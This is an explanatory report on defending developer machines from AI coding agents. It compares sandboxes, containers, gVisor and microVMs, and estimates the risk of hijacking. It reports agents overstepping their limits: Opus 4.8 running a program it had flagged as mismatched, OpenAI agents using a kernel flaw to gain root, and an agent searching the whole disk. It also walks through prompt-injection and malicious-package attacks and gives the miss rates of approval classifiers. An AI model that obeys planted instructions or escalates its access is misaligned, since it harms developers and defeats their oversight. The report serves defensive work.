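NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes an attack the company presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Its researchers created a fake Python project and posted a bug report whose instructions for reproducing the bug would download and run their code. A demonstration agent from Anthropic followed the instructions when its user asked for help with open issues. Cursor warned the user of the danger and refused.

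The researchers then moved the malicious code into a package and proposed adding the package to the project's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review the proposed changes, it installed the dependencies to test them. The package's code ran during installation and gave the researchers remote control of the computer. The researchers assumed that the user had let Cursor run commands without approval. Cursor's refusal of the first attack shows that its safeguards worked against an explicit instruction to download and run something, but the second attack only required it to install dependencies, which developers do every day.

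The AI Now Institute aimed its trap at developers who use an agent to check code for security problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* attributes the research, dated 8 July, to Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov. They took a real open-source library, added a malicious program disguised as a code checker, and edited the documentation to recommend running it. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user.

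Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex was in auto-review. In both modes, another model decides which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic estimates that auto mode fails to stop about 17% of overeager actions. Khlaaf and Milanov designed the trap for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

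The AI Now Institute reports repeated successes but no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The demonstration also stopped once the program was running, without attempting privilege escalation or a sandbox escape. The institute argues that sandboxes can't be relied on because they have had flaws, but its experiment didn't test this claim. It advises keeping any agent that can run code away from untrusted data altogether. Few developers could do this, since almost every project depends on packages from strangers. NVIDIA's more practical advice is to "assume prompt injection" and limit what a hijacked agent could reach.

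### Attacks that need no decision by the model

The package in NVIDIA's second attack would have worked just as well if the developer had installed it by hand. Once an installation script starts, it runs its author's code without any involvement from the model. The script can look for passwordless sudo, as the Shai-Hulud worm does, or contain a ready-made kernel exploit. Even a model that resisted every hidden instruction would start such a script by installing the package.

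Opening a project can cause a coding agent to run the project's code. Some versions of Claude Code did this before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic learned of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, the project's settings file named a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Anthropic fixed all three by making the program wait for the user's decision. Tests of the model's resistance to prompt injection would not have revealed these flaws, because the code ran before the model had read anything.

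### A rough estimate of the risk

An agent can take over the host only if a session turns hostile, the machine has a route to root, and the agent or code it has started can use that route. The risk is the product of these three probabilities, if each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold.

One possible cause is prompt injection, in which instructions in a document hijack the agent that reads it. Suppose an agent reads 100 hostile documents in a year and each has an independent 0.1% chance of hijacking it. The chance of at least one hijacking is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate. It would be about 1% at 0.01% per document and about 63% at 1% per document.

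The table below applies the 9.5% to three laptops with no sandbox. The other two probabilities are guesses, chosen to show how the estimate works. All three laptops have some way to gain root access, since OpenAI found hundreds of exploitable flaws even in the latest kernel.

| Laptop | A session turns hostile within a year | A route to root exists | The agent can use it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
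| Sudo without a password | 9.5% | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Sudo with a password, kernel months out of date | 9.5% | 100% | 50% | 4.8% |
| Sudo with a password, kernel up to date | 9.5% | 100% | 5% | 0.5% |

The estimate leaves out malicious packages, careless users and agents that overstep, all of which would raise the first chance. But an attacker who hijacks an unsandboxed agent can already take the developer's keys, and so may not try to get root.

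The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Anthropic's phishing prompt succeeded 24 times out of 25, so the result depended almost entirely on the wording. If hostile documents work the same way, an average of 0.1% could mean that one document in a thousand works nearly every time and the rest never do. Attackers copy what works, so a developer might encounter no effective document for a year and then find the same one in dozens of projects. If all 100 documents were copies of one text that either always worked or never did, the yearly chance of a successful attack would be only 0.1%, but a developer who encountered a working text would almost certainly be compromised.

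The benchmark results partly fit this pattern. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.4% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once 5.8% of the time, compared with the 4.8% that Gray Swan measured. For Fable 5, the predicted rate is 8.6% and the measured rate is 6.5%. Repeated attempts seem to add less than independence predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who keeps adapting can raise the success rate of each attempt, and an injected instruction that gets into an agent's saved notes can return in every later session.

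The three chances can also depend on one another. A developer who has turned off sudo's password prompt to save time may also be quicker to approve the agent's requests. An attacker who knows of a new kernel flaw can publish a package that carries the exploit, so the same package supplies both the hostile session and the ability to use the route.

Defences lower different parts of the product:

| Defence | Chance it mainly lowers | What can still get past it |
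|---|---|---|
| A model that resists prompt injection | A session turns hostile | Malicious packages, and instructions that the user pastes in |
| Approval prompts and automatic review | A session turns hostile | Harmful code inside a command that looks routine |
| Requiring a password for sudo and closing the Docker socket | A route exists | Software flaws |
| Installing updates promptly | A route exists | Flaws that nobody has reported or fixed |
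| An OS-level sandbox | A route exists | Flaws in the parts of the kernel it leaves open |
| A virtual machine | A route to the host exists | Flaws in the hypervisor, and shared files that the host later runs |
| Filters against writing exploits | The agent can use the route | Exploits that arrive ready-made in a package |

On the first laptop, a model ten times as resistant to injection would cut the estimated risk from 9.5% to about 1%. Requiring a password for sudo and keeping the kernel up to date would instead cut it to about 0.5%, if the guessed 5% is right. These two measures would also help against a malicious package, which the more resistant model would install as readily as the old one.

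## Sandboxes that keep the host's kernel and libraries

Requiring a password for sudo and updating the kernel make it harder for an agent to become root, but the agent can still do everything else the developer's account can. A sandbox blocks some of this, and lighter sandboxes still use the host's kernel and often its compilers and libraries.

### Separate accounts and Seatbelt

A developer can create a second account on the laptop and run the agent under that account. The kernel's ordinary permission checks then keep the agent out of any file that only the developer may open. The agent still shares the host's kernel, libraries, root services and network, and it can read files outside the home directory that are open to every account.

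The main inconvenience is that two accounts now have to work on the same project. jai's strict mode solves this with id-mapped mounts, which make the kernel translate each file's owner, but these don't work when the home directory is on an NFS network drive. The new account also starts without the developer's settings, logins and privately installed tools.

On macOS, Seatbelt restricts a process without changing the user account it runs under. The sandbox-exec program starts a command with a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and other operations, and the macOS kernel blocks whatever the profile forbids. The command runs on the host's file tree and gets an error when it tries to open a forbidden file. *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime*, a developer's blog post about confining an agent that has no sandbox of its own, explains that a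 profile can allow one service socket by its path and block the others.

Some everyday tools stop working under Seatbelt. Anthropic warns that several command-line programs can't verify secure connections inside Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac, and that Git can't reach a server over SSH. The sandbox also blocks Apple Events, the messages that Mac applications use to control one another, so a command can't open a browser window for a login. Developers can allow these messages, but a sandboxed command could then start other applications outside the sandbox.

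### Landlock, system-call filters and bubblewrap

Linux sandboxes usually combine several kernel features. Landlock lets an ordinary process give up access to parts of the file tree for itself and every program it starts. Seccomp filters limit system calls. The kernel normally offers all its services to every program, even those that don't need them all. Korchagin's *Sandboxing in Linux with zero lines of code* gives the example of a program that converts images, which has to read and write files but doesn't need the network. If a process makes a call its filter forbids, the kernel can end the process or return an error.

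Codex used Landlock to protect files and seccomp to block the network when Willison (2025) wrote *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*. It has since switched from Landlock to bubblewrap and kept seccomp, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Landlock blocks access to parts of the existing file tree, while bubblewrap gives a command a new view of the tree that can omit files. The host's kernel enforces the restrictions in both cases.

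Bubblewrap slows programs only slightly, but it needs user namespaces, which Ubuntu restricts. If this stops the sandbox from starting, OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests switching the restriction off, which affects every program on the computer. Anthropic instead recommends an AppArmor profile, which takes slightly more work but exempts only bubblewrap.

### One command under bubblewrap

Suppose the agent from the laptop session runs the project's tests in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux. The harness, which is outside the sandbox, starts bubblewrap with the test command and a list of folders the command may use. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace and rearranges the file tree there for this command.

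Bubblewrap first mounts the host's whole file tree read-only. It then places an empty folder over each folder the developer wants to hide and puts back any subfolders the agent needs. If the developer has hidden the home directory, a program can still list it without an error, but the list contains only the restored subfolders. The system libraries stay at their usual paths, so the dynamic linker loads the same cached copy of the C library that the host's other programs use.

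The project folder and a folder for temporary files have to be writable. Within the project, Claude Code keeps some files read-only because programs outside the sandbox act on them. These include Git's settings and hooks (programs that Git starts at certain moments), the settings folders of two common families of code editor, and Claude Code's own configuration. Cursor's flaws came from letting the agent change such files.

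The command also gets its own network namespace, with no connection to the developer's network. If the tests have to download something, the request goes through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to pass on permitted traffic. The proxy checks the requested server's name against a list of allowed names. Tools such as npm read the proxy's address from environment variables, but most database drivers don't use those variables and fail to connect. By default, the proxy accepts the server name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise where its data is going.

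A seccomp filter then stops the command from creating Unix sockets, which programs use to reach local services such as Docker. Like the filter that Docker tried against Copy Fail, it can't follow a reference into the program's memory, so it can't tell which socket the program is trying to reach. A Linux user therefore has to block all Unix sockets or none. *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* describes a setup that needed one socket for a package manager and had to allow them all. On a machine with Docker, that could include the socket that gives root access. On Linux, Claude Code users have to install this filter separately, and the sandbox starts without it if they don't.

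The test program now starts, and every program it launches inherits the same limits. Because bubblewrap sets no_new_privs, none of them can gain privileges by running a setuid program. They can load the host's libraries and write test results to the project folder.

### Containers with and without root

A container gets its file tree from an image, which is a prepared set of files. The container normally also has its own process list and network settings, and the host's kernel enforces the separation.

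Containers separate an agent from the host more than Anthropic's sandbox software does, but they aren't necessarily more secure. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the sandbox software's isolation as good and that of containers as dependent on the setup. A careful setup removes all Linux capabilities from the container, runs the agent as an ordinary user, makes the image's files read-only and cuts off the network. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks about 44 system calls, and an administrator can write one that blocks more.

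Rootless Docker and Podman map the container's root user to an ordinary account on the host, which limits the damage a process can do if it escapes. Anthropic also lists an option that adds this mapping to Docker's normal setup, though the daemon still runs as root.

A product's own sandbox may not work inside a container, because the container may block the operations that bubblewrap needs. In that case OpenAI suggests switching off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container alone. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's login details, and advises doing this only for trusted projects.

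Gemini CLI has a more serious problem when it runs in a Docker container and has to start a second container as its sandbox. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* tells users to share the host's Docker socket with the first container. On a Linux laptop whose Docker daemon runs as root, this gives Gemini CLI root-level access to the host, even if the commands it sends to the second container are well confined.

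### Why developers want the host's libraries visible

A project that builds on the developer's laptop depends on a particular compiler, language version and set of libraries, which the developer may have spent months adjusting. If the agent can use these inside the sandbox, its builds normally give the same results as the developer's. With a container, the developer has to put the tools into an image and update it whenever the project changes. Google lets Gemini CLI users supply their own images for this reason.

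*Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* chooses bubblewrap over a container to avoid maintaining a second toolchain. It rejects the alternative of connecting the host's files to the container because that would undo much of the isolation.

But a build doesn't need to read everything on the host. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex option that lets commands read only the project and the system paths that common tools require, and the user can add rules that hide files containing secrets. Many developers keep language tools in their home directories, so they would have to allow access to some folders there, as the OpenCode user did. This takes some trial and error, but the agent can then compile a program without being able to read the developer's SSH keys. Restricting reads this way doesn't reduce the risk from page-cache flaws, because the agent still reads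 the host's system libraries.

### What Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI do by default

Coding agents vary widely in their safety controls. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent limits only the cost and number of steps, while Codex combines written rules, a model that reviews requests and a sandbox on three operating systems. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer OS-level sandboxes, but a developer who just installs one and starts work may not be using the sandbox.

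| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No | The user turns it on |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt or a container |
| Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | A container |
| Windows, without a Linux environment | Its own Windows sandbox | None | Its own Windows sandbox or a container |
| What sandboxed commands can read | Almost any file the developer can | Almost any file the developer can | Most files under Seatbelt; the project and the image in a container |
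| What they can change | The project and temporary folders | The project and a temporary folder | The project |
| Network | Off | Off until someone approves a server | Open under the default Seatbelt profile |

*The table gives each sandbox's default settings once it is running.*

Codex has the safest defaults of the three. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex as enforcing file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. Claude Code's users have to turn the sandbox on, and if it can't start because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A separate setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

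Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. Hooks run with the developer's full access, as do local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give the agent extra tools. For developers who want all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own standalone sandbox software.

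Google offers six Seatbelt profiles for Gemini CLI. The default profile allows network access and broad file reading, so a hijacked agent could read an SSH key and send it to an attacker. The strictest profile limits file reading and writing and sends network traffic through a proxy. Codex and Claude Code also let the agent read most of the developer's files by default, but their network limits make it harder to send out stolen data.

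The products also protect different files inside the project. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so the agent has to leave the sandbox to commit its changes. Claude Code protects Git's hooks and settings but lets the agent make commits. It also protects the settings folders of common editors, which aren't on OpenAI's list of protected paths. An editor on the host may run tasks from those folders, so a Codex user may want to add a rule to protect them.

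### Who can let a command out

A build may need a server or folder that the sandbox blocks. All three products allow exceptions, so someone or something has to decide when to grant them.

In Codex, the user decides by default whether to allow a request to leave the sandbox. The user can hand this decision to a reviewer, another model that checks requests for signs of data theft, attempts to find login details, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. The user can also turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, so the agent has to work within its limits. Codex's full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

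In Claude Code, the agent may ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user has to approve the retry. In auto mode, the model that reviews actions, called a classifier, decides. In a mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without approval. If a developer has set a rule that allows a certain command to run without a prompt, perhaps because the sandbox seemed to make it safe, the same rule also approves an unsandboxed retry, which the developer may not have had in mind.

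In Gemini CLI, users can approve what Google calls a sandbox expansion, which gives a command the specific folder or network access it needs for one run and leaves its other restrictions in place. This is safer than Claude Code's retry, which removes all of the sandbox's restrictions from the command.

Some tools can't work in a sandbox. Docker commands fail in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing the necessary ones as exceptions. These commands run with the developer's full access and may follow instructions in a project file that the agent can edit. An agent could therefore use a permitted Docker command to do something the developer never intended, such as changing files owned by root on a Linux host.

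Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, so the classifier usually decides about retries in those sessions. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* describes the experiment that Anthropic cites to support this change. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what Anthropic was measuring. In each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

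The testers worked in an environment made for the experiment, so they had less to lose than developers on their own laptops and may have been less careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, while a skilled attacker would try to make one look routine. In a separate test, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The classifier probably catches more dangerous commands than a tired user would, but a determined attacker can keep trying until it misses one. Claude Code has a strict setting that turns off retries outside the sandbox, so only commands that the user has listed as exceptions can run there.

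Sandboxing can also reduce the number of decisions the user has to make. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in its internal use. That reduction depends on letting sandboxed commands run without approval, since Claude Code can also keep asking about each one. Fewer prompts may also improve security, although the 84% figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If sandboxing cut a session from 100 prompts to 16, the user might still be reading them at the end.

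### Protecting files from damage and keeping them secret

A sandbox that stops an agent from deleting a file may still let the agent read it. jai separates these two kinds of protection, called integrity and confidentiality, and its three modes offer different amounts of each.

| jai mode | Account that runs the agent | Home directory the agent sees | Can the agent damage the original files? | Can the agent read private files? |
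|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | The developer's | The real one, with changes saved separately | Only in folders the developer opens | Yes, except those jai hides |
| Bare | The developer's | Empty | Only in folders the developer opens | Those outside the home directory |
| Strict | A separate account | Empty | Only in folders the developer opens | Only in folders the developer opens |

An agent in casual mode could read a password from a settings file and post it on the internet, because jai doesn't restrict the network in any mode. Casual mode is therefore suitable for an agent that makes mistakes, but it is a poor defence against one that an attacker has hijacked. Strict mode would hide the password, but it wouldn't protect secrets in the project folder, which the agent has to read to work.

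jai's *Run the agent. Keep your files* explains that the tool starts in casual mode unless the user gives the sandbox a name, in which case it uses strict mode. A developer could easily overlook this difference. Both modes need only a word in front of the usual command, whereas a developer who uses bubblewrap directly has to specify the file view, often in a long script.

jai is unusually open about its limits. Its developers call it a casual sandbox and don't claim that it would stop a determined attacker. It has no seccomp filter, and they recommend a proper container or virtual machine for code from unknown sources, for work that needs network isolation, and for any machine where an escape would have severe consequences. They designed jai for a tool that its user broadly trusts, and note that most of the reported accidents with agents so far have involved lost files.

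### The disagreement over a shared kernel

*Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* accepts that virtual machines give the strongest isolation but considers kernel exploits "well outside the threat model that matters for an AI coding agent". It argues that anyone seriously worried about them shouldn't run the work on a workstation at all. Its author became concerned after asking an agent for a banner with the logo of Terraform, a program for managing servers, and seeing it search the computer's entire disk for a copy. The agent was already running in a virtual machine, but it could still reach other projects stored there. A sandbox that hid those projects would have helped more than giving the agent a separate kernel.

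Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* argues that recent kernel flaws that gave ordinary users root suggest containers aren't a sufficient boundary. In LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*, Edera founder Alex Zenla argues that one serious kernel bug can defeat every protection the kernel enforces, including seccomp and AppArmor, and that agents are good at finding such bugs. Edera sells hypervisor-based isolation, so it benefits from this argument.

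Zenla cites the SandboxEscapeBench results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as evidence against shared kernels. These results are weaker evidence than Zenla suggests, because many of the escapes used bad settings, which a developer can fix while still sharing the kernel. Claude Mythos Preview's later success on the kernel tasks is stronger evidence.

Zenla is mainly concerned with servers where thousands of customers share one kernel and any of them might attack the others. Snowflake, a data company, has faced this risk because it runs its customers' programs. According to its *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* (2026), its old sandbox allowed only listed system calls, but popular Python packages kept needing others. Some of those calls were too dangerous to allow because of known kernel exploits, so Snowflake moved to gVisor. A laptop has no other customers to protect, but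 there too, a seccomp filter strict enough to block most kernel exploits would break some of the developer's tools.

The OpenCode user's view is mostly right for an agent that makes careless mistakes. Such an agent does harm through files and passwords it already has permission to use, and an OS-level sandbox can take that permission away. The view is also mostly right for an agent that follows a hidden instruction to steal a key, provided the sandbox hides the key and limits the network. It is less convincing for an agent that keeps trying when it can't finish a task, since OpenAI's agents used a published kernel flaw to become root in July 2026.

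A separate kernel matters most when the agent runs code from strangers, because a malicious package may contain a kernel exploit. Ignoring this threat made more sense before OpenAI's October run showed how cheap such exploits have become. A developer whose agent works on a familiar project with few new packages can reasonably accept a shared kernel and keep it up to date. An agent that regularly downloads and tests unfamiliar projects is running untrusted code, for which jai's developers recommend a proper container or virtual machine. Of the two, only the virtual machine would keep a kernel exploit away from the host's kernel.

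## Virtual machines and separate computers

A kernel exploit works only against the kernel that handles the attacker's system calls. In a virtual machine, that kernel belongs to the guest, the system running inside. Suppose the agent from the laptop session is running in a virtual machine and installs a malicious package that carries an exploit for Copy Fail. The exploit alters files in the guest's page cache and gives the package's code root in the guest. The code can then read everything in the guest, including any tokens the developer has put there. It can't alter the C library that the host's root services load, because the host keeps a separate copy in its own memory.

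Code in a virtual machine can reach the host only through a flaw in the software that separates the two or through something they share. Becoming root in the guest helps with both, because root can send requests to the virtual hardware that an ordinary process can't, and can open anything shared with the guest. A careful designer therefore assumes that the agent will eventually become root in the guest. Updating the guest promptly makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* describes an exploit that gave root on recent versions of Debian and Ubuntu and was public before any fix existed.

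The hypervisor's security depends on how it handles the guest's requests. When a program in the guest saves a file, the guest's kernel turns the request into instructions for a virtual disk. The hypervisor carries these out, usually by writing to a large file on the host. It handles network traffic in a similar way. A guest can send far fewer kinds of request than a process that can make hundreds of different system calls. However, a mistake in how the hypervisor handles any of the guest's requests could let the guest run code on the host.

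### What each arrangement still shares

gVisor, a Google project, provides some of this separation without a virtual machine. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When the agent's process makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and does as much of the work as it can, using its own code for tasks such as networking. It asks the host's kernel for the rest, and a seccomp filter limits which calls it may make. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 84 permitted calls. The agent generally can't exploit a flaw in a part of the host's kernel that gVisor never uses, and their analysis puts Copy Fail in this category. If the agent found a flaw in gVisor itself, it would still have to attack the host's kernel through those 84 calls.

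gVisor doesn't support every Linux feature, so some programs fail. It also needs a Linux host, so a developer with a Mac would have to run it inside a virtual machine. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in its chat product, claude.ai.

A microVM has a real Linux kernel, usually a reduced one, and only a few virtual devices, which leaves less hypervisor code for the guest to attack. A full virtual machine has more devices and can run a complete desktop. On a Mac it can run macOS, which a developer needs for testing Mac applications. Features such as a shared clipboard make a full virtual machine more convenient, but each one is another connection to the host.

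Running the agent in a cloud environment or on a spare computer keeps it off the developer's laptop. An agent that escaped a cloud sandbox would reach the provider's machine first. The separation is never complete, because the developer still has to give the agent a project and usually access to some accounts.

| Arrangement | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | What it still shares with the developer's computer |
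|---|---|---|
| gVisor | A substitute kernel running as a program on the host | The host's kernel, through a limited set of calls, and any folders passed in |
| MicroVM | Its own, usually reduced | The processor, the hypervisor, shared folders and forwarded network ports |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | The same, often with a clipboard and more virtual devices |
| Cloud environment | One on the provider's machine | Connected folders, and the accounts the agent can use |
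| Spare computer | Its own, on its own hardware | The local network, accounts, and the code that comes back |

### A comparison of five sandboxes

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products on one Linux server in May 2026. They assumed a single operator who runs untrusted code on their own infrastructure, which is close to the position of a developer running an agent. They excluded attacks between customers on a shared machine, attacks on management software, and leaks through the processor's hardware.

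The study uses six measures. Three concern how the sandbox is built: how much privileged code a program inside can reach, what the program can learn about the host, and whether the operator can add further Linux protections. The other three are the record of published flaws, how quickly fixes reach users, and the amount of public fuzzing (feeding software many generated inputs to find bugs). Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't try to break out of any product, and they declined to combine the measures into a ranking because operators have different priorities.

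| Product | Boundary | Published flaws that could allow an escape to the host, over two years | Checks that revealed details of the host, out of 28 | Version of the isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM, using Cloud Hypervisor | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| e2b, run by the user | MicroVM, using Firecracker | 2 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM, using libkrun | None published | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
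| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 0 | 2 | Current |
| Daytona | Container, using runc | 4 | 10 | Current |

Daytona, the only container product, shares the host's kernel and revealed the most about the host. Its default settings make this worse by running every container in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's normal seccomp filter and AppArmor policy. Users can't restore these protections without changing Daytona's source code.

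Counts of published flaws favour a separate kernel even more than the table suggests. The five isolation programs had a total of 11 published flaws of any kind in two years, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. A container exposes the host to any of those kernel flaws that an ordinary program can trigger, whereas in a microVM they normally affect only the guest. Flaw counts are a rough guide at best, because they also depend on how much code there is and how many people examine it.

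Microsandbox's clean record isn't evidence that it is safe. Its hypervisor, libkrun, has no published flaws, but it also has no public fuzzing or published academic study, so few people may have looked for flaws. Among the five products, only gVisor has continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automated checks only confirmed that the programs compiled. One of the programs covered the virtual disk code, where a security researcher later found a serious flaw by hand.

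The study also looked for 14 kernel features that have helped attackers gain root or escape containers. A program could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. These counts are hard to compare, because most of the features that a program reaches in microsandbox belong to the guest's kernel, whereas in Daytona they belong to the host's. In arrakis, ordinary programs in the guest can use the processor's virtualisation features, so it exposes more privileged code than the other microVMs do.

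### Flaws in the hypervisor, and fixes that don't arrive

Until 2026, neither Firecracker nor Cloud Hypervisor had a published flaw that Andronchik and Lokhmakov classed as a confirmed escape to the host. Three potential or limited escapes then appeared within about four months. One was a memory error in a Firecracker virtual device, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Another, in the helper program that sets up Firecracker's confinement, could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Neither came with a demonstration of full control. The third was the flaw in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk, rated 8.9, which an attacker could develop into a complete escape, according to the official advisory.

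An attacker who takes over a hypervisor gets the rights of the account it runs under. In the study's default installations, the isolation software for all five products ran as root on the host. A filter on the hypervisor's own system calls would still limit what the attacker could do. Firecracker's filter permits only 55 calls, but Microsandbox's hypervisor had no such filter. A developer comparing microVM products should check which account the hypervisor uses and what restricts it, as well as whether the guest has its own kernel.

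On Linux, part of the hypervisor's work happens in KVM, the component of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines on the processor. In 2026 Linux Magazine listed PwnEscape, a flaw in KVM that lets a guest escape to the host. KVM has the kernel's full rights, so restricting the account the hypervisor runs under may not contain an attack on KVM. A Linux laptop that runs its agent in a virtual machine therefore still needs prompt kernel updates. Macs don't use KVM, but Apple's virtualisation software can have flaws of its own.

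Fixes for hypervisors come out quickly but may not reach the people who need them. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always published a fix on the day they announced a flaw, partly because they keep flaws secret until a fix is ready. gVisor's developers released fixes for its four most recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws entered the public catalogue.

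The delays came from products that build on this software. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, although 12 newer releases had come out. That version was 471 days old, but Arrakis users had been without a fix for the virtual disk flaw for only about a week, and without a fix for another flaw, which could expose the host's files, for at least 90 days. Users who ran e2b themselves had lacked the fix for Firecracker's memory error for at least 44 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't determine which version of Firecracker e2b's cloud service used, and its customers can't check either.

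Daytona had the weakest boundary, but its container software had all the available fixes, while two of the three microVM products were behind on theirs. An out-of-date microVM is probably still safer than a privileged container on a host with an unpatched kernel, but a developer who never updates the microVM gradually loses some of that advantage.

### SideKernel, and why many developers run no sandbox

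*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people and found that most of the 68 who used coding agents ran them without a sandbox. Of these users, 26 (38.2%) used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 never had. Among the 35, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis informally surveyed people reachable through professional contacts, a startup community and Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so the true rate of sandbox use among developers may well be lower. But 7 of the 35 said that the sandbox built into their agent was enough, so some people counted as never having used a sandbox may have been using one. Of the 26 current users, 12 used Docker's microVM product (Docker Sandboxes), 9 used a full virtual machine, and 2 kept a separate computer for the agent.

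The 33 current and former users most often complained about setting up tools and logins from scratch, getting network ports to work, and sharing files. Only four complained about speed. Prasakis designed SideKernel, a microVM for Claude Code on macOS, to address the three main complaints. Under its threat model, the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and has full privileges inside the sandbox.

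When a developer starts SideKernel in a project folder, it opens a Linux guest with that folder shared and Claude Code installed. SideKernel copies the developer's Claude Code skills, plugins and agent definitions into the guest. Packages the developer installs there can persist between sessions. To get a file from elsewhere on the Mac, the agent has to request it, and the developer approves the request in a window outside the guest. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel forwards the port to the Mac, so the developer can test a web application in their usual browser.

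The agent's credentials stay on the Mac. A small proxy outside the guest intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and adds the credentials, so an attacker who becomes root in the guest can't copy them. The attacker could probably still use the developer's account through the proxy while the session lasts. The first login inside the guest is an exception, because SideKernel has to read the credentials there before deleting them.

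Prasakis accepts two risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder, and a hostile agent could use automatic port forwarding to offer a malicious service on the developer's Mac. The network is also open unless the developer turns on a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's servers.

Prasakis's evaluation used 23 tests of whether a product had a built-in way to do something, with notes on how many extra actions it took. It did not measure slowdown or extra memory use.

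| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel's developer also designed and ran the tests, so its high score isn't surprising. Docker Sandboxes tied with SideKernel but gives the user finer control over network access, which matters for security. It shows which sites the agent contacts and lets the user permit particular ones, while SideKernel can only open the network or close it to everything but Anthropic. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. As a Linux system, SideKernel also can't build or test native Mac applications.

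Even so, the design partly answers the objection that a virtual machine forces developers to maintain a second set of tools. They still have to install Linux versions of their compilers, but only once, and the files, settings and logins they use most carry over.

### SharedRoot

A virtual machine with a sound hypervisor can still expose the host if the developer or the product shares too much with the guest. The clearest example is Claude Cowork, whose local version runs code in a Linux virtual machine. Anthropic says the guest can see the workspace and a configuration folder, but "nothing else on the host is visible".

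On 23 July 2026, the company Accomplish AI published a finding it called SharedRoot. The Hacker News reports that Cowork had also mounted the Mac's entire disk inside the virtual machine, with write access. Only the guest's root account could see this mount. Each Cowork session ran under a temporary account without root rights, so Anthropic's description was accurate for the agent's normal account but wrong for the guest's root account.

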